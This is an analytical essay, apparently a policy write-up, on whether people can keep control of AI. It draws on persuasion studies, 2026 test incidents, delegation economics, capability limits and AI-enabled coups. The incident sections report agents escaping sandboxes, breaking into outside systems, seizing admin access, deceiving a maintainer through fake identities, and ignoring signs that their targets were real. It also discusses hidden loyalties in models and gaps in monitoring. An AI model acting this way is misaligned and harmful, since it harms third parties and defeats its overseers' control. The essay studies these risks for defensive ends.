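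An AI also can't get rich by betting if its forecasts are only as accurate as the market's. If a bet that pays $1 costs 60 cents and has a 60% chance of winning, buying it earns nothing on average, so a trader has to forecast more accurately than the market price to make a profit. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at predicting American interest rate decisions. An AI could still earn money in other ways, such as selling software, but it would need customers and somewhere to keep the money.

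### How well AI persuades

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but the evidence from 2026 is much less favourable to this one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The experts could choose their issues, prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI remained more persuasive even after they used a coaching tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written. In the final study, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

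Giving to charity costs money, but it isn't clearly against the donor's interest. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested more directly whether a chatbot can persuade people to act against their own interest. Participants chose between two virtual index funds that tracked the same index, one of which would leave them worse off however the market moved. A chatbot told to promote the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points compared with no advice. It was about as effective when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank with a stake in the choice. It also reduced that share by 13.6 points more than human advisers who earned a commission for promoting the worse fund.

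Most of those advisers were ordinary participants, not the trained people Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, people who said they worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The chatbot also misled people who didn't know which fund was worse, which is easier than persuading someone to accept a loss knowingly. Even so, the prediction now looks wrong for text conversations, and Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small model well behind the best available by then.

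This makes persuasion a more plausible route to power than it seemed in 2025. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that coached experts could match the AI when it had to reply at human speed and with messages of human length, so its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. An organisation could impose similar limits on an AI that talks to staff with critical responsibilities, without making the model any less capable.

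### When agents broke through a barrier

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That total doesn't distinguish agents that broke through a barrier from those that didn't face one. Three first-hand reports from the summer make it possible to tell them apart: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three concern tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the testers could see what the models could do.

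| Who ran or commissioned the test | Intended internet access | Actual internet access | Outside targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | None until agents broke through | Hugging Face and accounts on other services |
| Anthropic | None | Open by mistake | Three organisations |
| AISI | Open | Open | An open-source software project and people connected with it |

OpenAI's case is the clearest example of AI agents gaining power they were not given. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used previously unknown software flaws to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

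Their behaviour resembled instrumental convergence in that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might help the group. But unlike the perfect planners in Turner and colleagues' theorems, most of the agents were acting on a mistake. They already had the right answer but thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. An agent can evidently seek power when it has nothing to gain, so removing the benefit won't always prevent the attempt.

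Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The incident also partly supports the idea that AI systems can act as a collective. The agents divided the work and pooled computing power from separate runs, which made them more capable than any one agent alone. But they also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. One agent paused because it doubted that it had permission, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. An unverified message was enough to persuade it, although Patel thinks authority and trust are hard to gain.

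This weakens premise 3, because nobody had granted the agents the access they used. It doesn't show that granted access is unimportant. The barrier failed at one internal service that the test computers could reach and that had its own internet connection. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors on these tests. It later found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Of Aguirre's five kinds of control, limits on behaviour failed repeatedly over several weeks, but OpenAI could still stop the runs once it understood what was happening.

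OpenAI also found that giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. Even that reduction may not be enough at scale. If the original rate were one in 1,000 runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 100,000, and a company that did a million runs would expect ten such incidents.

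Some barriers depend less on flawless software. For example, no software flaw can reverse a physical one-way link, so an agent on the receiving end would have to find another connection or persuade a person to enter its commands. More capable systems will probably find more software flaws, which makes physical separation more valuable for critical processes than another layer of permissions.

### When access was wider than people intended

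After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left Claude connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

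The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company's systems, but continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't, then released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic notes that this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that they do.

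Mythos 5 also provides a small piece of evidence about money as a route to power. At one point it needed to pay for a phone number. It tried several ways to get the money, failed at all of them, and found a way to do without. Although it could break into a company's network, it couldn't get even this small sum because getting money depended on access it didn't have.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. They don't weaken premise 3 much, because Claude used a connection that people had left open. The incidents do weaken premise 2, that people can identify the processes able to carry serious harm. To withhold control, people have to know what they have already granted, and here nobody checked carefully enough what the test was connected to, because a test that contains only fictional companies looks harmless.

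AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, a rate of one run in 35. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, but that figure covers many different tests and counts only break-ins, so it can't be compared with AISI's.

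No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment, but the connection let the agents reach people, which AISI hadn't considered. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several online identities and using them to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It is still unclear how far the agents believed they were in a test.

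This too weakens premise 2, because AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Together with Anthropic's incidents, it strengthens premise 4, that nobody can yet assure a system's alignment or reliability. These models had been through safety training, and neither organisation expected them to go as far as they did.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This tempers the findings of the persuasion experiments. The maintainer could inspect the agent's code and had a professional reason to be suspicious, while participants in an experiment usually have neither advantage. But AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

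Maintainers' vigilance is also a weak defence against an agent that can keep trying. If each maintainer had a 5% chance of approving malicious code, an agent that approached 50 projects would have a 92% chance of getting it into at least one. Requiring two independent approvals at each project would reduce that to 12%, provided neither reviewer was one of the agent's fake identities.

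## Whether people will keep withholding control

The other main objection to withholding control is that people may not keep withholding it. Even perfect barriers around critical processes would not prevent a catastrophe if companies and governments kept handing over control to AI systems because they benefited from doing so. The objection depends only on people responding to ordinary incentives, so it applies even if no AI is hostile.

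### From a first grant to dependence

Suppose an AI suggests routes for a freight company, and human dispatchers approve them. Letting the AI dispatch the lorries would save the dispatchers' wages and a few minutes on every delivery. The company would keep all the savings but bear only part of the risk, because a serious error could also jam a port that other companies use. If it then cut its prices, its rivals would have to delegate too or lose customers. Meanwhile, the company's dispatchers would leave or get out of practice, until it could no longer turn off the AI without stopping deliveries.

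There is some evidence that skills fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to help them find precancerous growths. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

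Lost skills make it expensive to undo a mistaken grant of control. Suppose delegating saves the freight company $2 million a year before counting the AI's errors, which its managers expect to cost $1 million a year. The errors actually cost $4 million, so delegating loses the company $2 million a year. If the managers find out in the first year, while the dispatchers still work there, switching back might cost $1 million, which the company would recover in six months. After five years, it might have to rebuild the department for $10 million, which would take five years to recover. Managers who plan three years ahead would keep the AI, even though they knew delegating had been a mistake.

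### Two firms that both delegate

Competition can lead companies to delegate even when they understand the risks from the start. Suppose two freight companies, A and B, each earn $10 million a year while people control dispatch. Delegating dispatch to an AI saves a company $2 million a year and takes another $2 million in profit from its rival if the rival hasn't delegated. But each company's AI also causes expected accident losses of $6 million a year, with $1 million falling on the company itself, $3 million on its rival and $2 million on the public. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

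| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A delegates | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Company A earns $3 million more by delegating, whatever B does: $13 million instead of $10 million if B keeps control, and $8 million instead of $5 million if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and each earns $8 million, although each would have earned $10 million if neither had delegated. The public also loses $4 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep control wouldn't solve it, because each company would gain by secretly breaking it.

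Now suppose that the law makes each company pay for all the damage its AI does, including its rival's losses and the public's.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |
| A delegates | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |

Keeping control is now better for each company whatever the other does. Under liability, a company could still profit from safer kinds of delegation. If it could limit its AI's expected losses to $1 million, the savings from delegating would exceed the harm.

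However, delegating is worth $4 million to a company before any accident losses, so liability will deter it only if it expects to bear more than $4 million of the $6 million. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, the company would expect to bear $3.5 million and would delegate anyway.

Liability is weakest against the rare catastrophes that withholding control is meant to prevent, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the $6 million is a 1% yearly chance of a $600 million disaster, a company worth $100 million has an expected cost of only $1 million a year.

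A regulator can act before the disaster, for example by requiring people to keep control of dispatch. A company gains $3 million a year by breaking this rule, so if inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine has to be more than $15 million to deter violations. The regulator could instead require insurance for the full $600 million, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect the AI. Neither rule helps much if the rival operates from a country without such a rule.

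It can also be hard to say who should pay for what an AI agent does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents act through "A-corps", legal entities that AIs run and people own. One objection is that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power by letting AIs control much of the economy. The paper replies that AI will become a growing part of the economy anyway, and the returns have to go somewhere. That is a fair reason to want human owners, but it assumes the delegation that withholding control is meant to limit.

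### Losing control without a takeover

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the competitive argument from one market to the whole economy. They describe an "erosion of control" in which AI systems begin with emails and paperwork and go on to run departments and supply chains. Companies then need more AI to keep up with the pace AI has set. Eventually nobody can shut the systems down without cutting off people's livelihoods. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without any AI seizing it.

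The argument holds only if refusing AI puts a company or an army at a serious disadvantage, people lose the skills to manage without it, and nobody coordinates to stop the process. Dependence must also lead to a loss of control, which is more doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, but people still decide how to run the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. They say permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

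The premise that competition pushes people to give AI more control is easier to believe because Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept it themselves. They warn about the erosion of human control, but they also call the careful integration of AI into military command and control "increasingly essential for military strength".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how dependence could turn into a loss of control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. For example, a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does their work, the government may lose much of its reason to listen to people, even if they can still vote.

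Economic incentives would push in this direction because a company can copy a trained AI cheaply, while a person takes years to train. Investment in human skill would then fall, making people even less competitive. Losses in one area would also add to losses in another. For instance, companies with few workers could use their wealth to influence the media and the law, which would make it harder to pass limits on AI.

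The most debatable premise in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's labour. Many countries treat pensioners well although most pensioners no longer work, which suggests that votes and shared values also matter a lot. But pensioners live in societies where most other adults work, so they are weak evidence about a society where hardly anyone does. The argument also depends on AI replacing people in most roles rather than assisting them, and on people being unable to reverse the process once they notice it.

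Important work could start to drift away from what people want even if AI only assists them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. Such a team might produce work that doesn't reflect its human members' values but still win customers because it is faster.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default. But it doesn't show that people would succeed, and Jedlička's own list of social forces includes lock-in, which would help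 to keep AI in place.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits they recommend on access and permissions to erode. As AI becomes more useful, they argue, economic gains and rivalry between countries will eventually make the limits undesirable or too difficult to maintain. Society would then enter the "state of vulnerability", in which a trigger is enough to cause a loss of control. They add that nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and conclude that a loss of control would probably follow sooner or later unless people prevented it indefinitely with testing, monitoring, control measures and emergency plans.

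The argument that a loss of control will happen "sooner or later" holds only if the yearly risk falls slowly or not at all. If the chance stayed at 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century and keep rising towards certainty. But if it started at 1% and better safeguards cut it by a tenth each year, the chance of a loss of control ever happening would be just under 10%.

A malfunction must also be serious enough to cause a loss of control, and most malfunctions are minor. Stix and colleagues account for this by defining a society as vulnerable only if a trigger would be enough to cause that loss. But this definition makes it harder to show that society will become vulnerable. They say the most robust intervention today is to avoid vulnerability by keeping advanced AI out of the riskiest uses, though elsewhere they call avoiding it implausible given the pressures.

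### Whether poor control is bad business

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. They accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety, as in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They think this happened because the harm fell on customers and workers, who couldn't easily judge the danger. Once regulation made companies pay for the harm, they stopped competing this way, much as liability changes the result for the two freight companies.

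Their main modern evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but they thought it too early to say how much its approach would hurt the company.

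They believe safety helped Waymo succeed, which is plausible, but four companies are a small sample. They also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, so the case supports regulation at least as much as market forces. Car crashes are also frequent enough to reveal an unsafe company early, and it is usually clear whose car was involved. A company whose AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe might look safe, and outsell its more careful rivals, until the catastrophe happened.

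Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, the companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow to respond. A harm such as a teenager's depression is hard to trace to a particular algorithm, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

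Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which is a large omission because an army can't rely on a regulator to restrain its enemy, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a force without AI to be outmatched. For civilian uses, Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race, since accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They compare this to nuclear power, which caused a public backlash instead of an arms race. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI failure that spreads across borders through the internet or a shared power grid.

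In April 2025 they had not yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch.

### How much people had delegated by late 2026

AI companies have delegated more to AI than most organizations have. Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff and systems contributed in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

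That makes careful review much harder. Suppose an engineer used to contribute 100 lines a day and can properly check 1,000. At 4,500 lines a day, the engineer could check less than a quarter and would have to rely on automatic tests or other AI systems for the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development as a whole, not just writing code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) covered the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact number deserves some caution. It put the figure at under 1% in February. People still supervise the work, but AI research is one of the high-stakes settings that Stix and colleagues list, and one of the leading companies went from almost no AI-led work to a quarter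 in about six months.

Individual users also grant more autonomy with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it about 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they weren't simply paying less attention. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which works only if they can spot a mistake before it does harm.

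In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so oversight was least common where mistakes are probably hardest to notice. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

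People using AI have kept more control over the direction of their work than over its execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Anthropic (2026) also let a Stanford laboratory study conversations with Claude from April and May. The researchers found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, but set the direction in nearly three quarters of them and usually adapted what Claude produced.

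People can also delegate everyday tasks to consumer agents. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

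This and the spread of AI through infrastructure are evidence against the expectation of slow adoption, at least for software and personal errands. They are weaker evidence about critical processes, which can require safety inspections that letting an agent send emails does not.

### Small permissions, large totals

As with the half-million household heaters, individually harmless grants of control to consumer agents can add up. If 10 million people each let a copy of the same model move up to $500 between their bank accounts, the copies could together move up to $5 billion.

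If a false report spread that a bank was failing, people would hear it at different times and many would ignore it, but copies of one model might all read it within minutes and reach the same conclusion. Their withdrawals could then make the bank fail before anyone had checked the report. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails only because its customers believe it will.

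Whoever can change the model also has power over the total. A company that updates the model changes the behaviour of all 10 million copies at once, and a thief who stole the means to issue updates could do the same. Control over updates gives a single supplier influence over $5 billion, which no user agreed to when giving one agent $500.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than the accident and recommend decentralisation. If ten different models shared the 10 million users equally, an error in one would move at most $500 million. Decentralisation helps less if the models were trained on similar data or all rely on the same false report. A bank or regulator would also need to limit how much money agents can move in total, which would first require counting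 the agents.

### Promises to keep control

Some companies have promised to resist these pressures. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

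The following month, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop the model in the middle of any task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

These standards are sensible, but the draft mostly concerns how models behave and does little to limit what customers let them control. A freight company could hand all its dispatching to a model that follows the code perfectly. The model would accept shutdown, but if the company had lost its dispatchers, it couldn't operate without the model.

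The promise to fail a task also has a commercial cost. If Microsoft's models gave up on jobs that a rival's models finished by bending a rule, some customers would move to the rival, unless regulators held both companies to the same standard.

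## Limiting what AI can do compared with limiting what it controls

Withholding control requires restraint from every company, army and ministry that could connect an AI to a critical process. A limit on capability would require restraint only from the developers able to train the most advanced models, so it appeals to anyone who doubts that promises like Microsoft's will hold. But the two limits cover different dangers and fail in different ways.

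| | Limits on power | Limits on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Accidents and misaligned systems, in the processes people close off | Misuse and loss of control, where the danger comes from abilities above the limit |
| Who must comply | Everyone who runs a critical process | Every developer able to exceed the limit |
| How to check | Inspect connections, logins and gateways | Measure computing power, prediction scores or test results |
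| What people give up | Some speed and labour savings in those processes | Whatever a stronger model would have done, in every field |
| If the limit fails | Harm through one operator's equipment, unless others share the flaw | The capability may spread to everyone |

If 10,000 operators run critical processes and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, about ten will do so, each with its own equipment. If five developers each have a 5% chance of exceeding an agreed capability limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one does, and that developer can sell the result worldwide. So limits on power will almost certainly fail somewhere. Limits on capability may not fail at all, but a single failure could affect everybody.

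A ceiling on capability would not prevent accidents like Knight Capital's or Boeing's, because any ceiling people are likely to agree on would still allow systems far more capable than an order router. Limits on power would not prevent misuse, which a capability ceiling could reduce.

### When a person supplies the access

An AI that controls nothing can still help people who have a great deal of control. For example, a chatbot that only answers questions has been granted no power, but a technician at a virus laboratory who consults it already has access to the lab and its equipment.

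CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares gaining the ability to cause harm to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is the resources they already have, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and authority. AI can add some of the missing rungs. For example, it can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges.

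In biology, AI has mostly expanded what people can plan, rather than what they can do in a laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used an advanced model rather than the internet alone. The probability rises by a smaller factor. If one person in ten could do it with the internet, about one in three could do it with the model. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps, but a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, and those models were old by late 2026. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 that worked. This required experts, specially adapted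 models and a great deal of laboratory work.

The same help from AI can be much more useful to someone who is already highly capable. In this hypothetical example, an attack needs a design, materials and laboratory skill, and AI raises the chance of getting the design right to 80%.

| | Design without AI | Materials | Laboratory work | All three without AI | All three with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
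| Novice | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Laboratory insider | 30% | 90% | 80% | 22% | 58% |

The novice becomes 16 times as likely to succeed but still almost certainly fails, while the insider's chance rises by 36 percentage points. Novices would add more to the total danger than insiders only if about 200 of them tried for every insider who did. Not giving the AI control over critical processes changes none of these figures.

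Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defences against misuse belong mainly at the points of attack. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on what the user does with the email. Making the model refuse would also block the marketing. They would rather rely on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training.

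CSIS similarly recommends protecting whichever barrier AI is weakening. For biology, that includes screening synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. An update to the American screening framework was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished when CSIS wrote. Screening limits power too, but it limits what people can do. A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order withholds an affordance from the customer, whether or not an AI helped with the design.

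The reply is strongest where an attack has to pass through a few places that somebody can guard. It is weaker for a pathogen that is already spreading, because anyone can be infected and a vaccine takes time. Hacking falls somewhere in between. Attackers can choose among millions of badly maintained computers, but defenders can use the same AI. CSIS reports that systems in an American government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Limiting AI's hacking ability would also take some of that help away from defenders.

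### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Keeping a person in charge of an AI does not protect against that person misusing it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

Forethought starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to a single leader. For instance, a government might buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without anyone deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

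The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build it into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, and eventually some models with this loyalty would run military equipment. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

Both these routes require AI systems to hold important positions in an army or government, so withholding control would block them or at least make them harder. It would do much less to prevent Forethought's other route, in which a few people get exclusive use of superhuman AI. They could use it to design weapons, plan a campaign or break into military robots that the state already operates. The AI wouldn't need any official power, because its users could act on its advice or give it access they had stolen.

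Alignment doesn't remove the danger either, because an AI that faithfully did what its user intended would be ideal for a user who intended a coup. However, Forethought's scenarios require systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as cyber attack and strategic planning. AI was well below that level when the report appeared.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures limit power, and they apply to people as well as machines. If the systems were split evenly among four suppliers, whoever had the secret loyalty of one supplier's systems would control about a quarter of the force. That helps, but Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

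It also recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has a monopoly. This conflicts with the usual advice to restrict access in order to prevent misuse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it. They would restrict the most advanced models to vetted organisations and record every use. When fewer people have such a model, fewer can misuse it, but those who have it gain a greater advantage over everyone else. Giving access to rival companies, courts and legislatures would be a reasonable compromise, if they are independent of one another.

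### A ceiling on how capable AI may become

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

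Altman and Brockman argue for limiting AI capability even if AI is perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this argument, limiting capability partly serves to keep limits on power enforceable, since people can't supervise systems they don't understand. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

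For the measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it to do anything else. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

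Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity can't be lower than 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the best current score would have taken more than two years to reach at the old pace but would take about four months at the new one.

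OpenAI measured these scores on code from its own private codebase. Other developers can't simply run the same test, so a limit that applied to every developer would need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against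 o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily cheat by changing the training in a way that worsens the loss without making the model weaker. A limit on the early stage would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

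These are good objections to relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Somebody independent would have to test the finished models. A developer normally tries hard to draw out a model's abilities because a high score helps sell it, but if a high score meant having to stop, the developer would have a reason not to try.

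### Taking hacking material out of the training data

A developer can also try to remove one dangerous ability and leave the rest. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It left cyberattack material out of the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

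Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. The new model gained 48 points with the removal and would have gained 57.5 without it, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that understands how software works can find out how it breaks, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding without ruining the model for its customers. Removal may work better for subjects that depend on specialised facts and overlap less with everyday uses.

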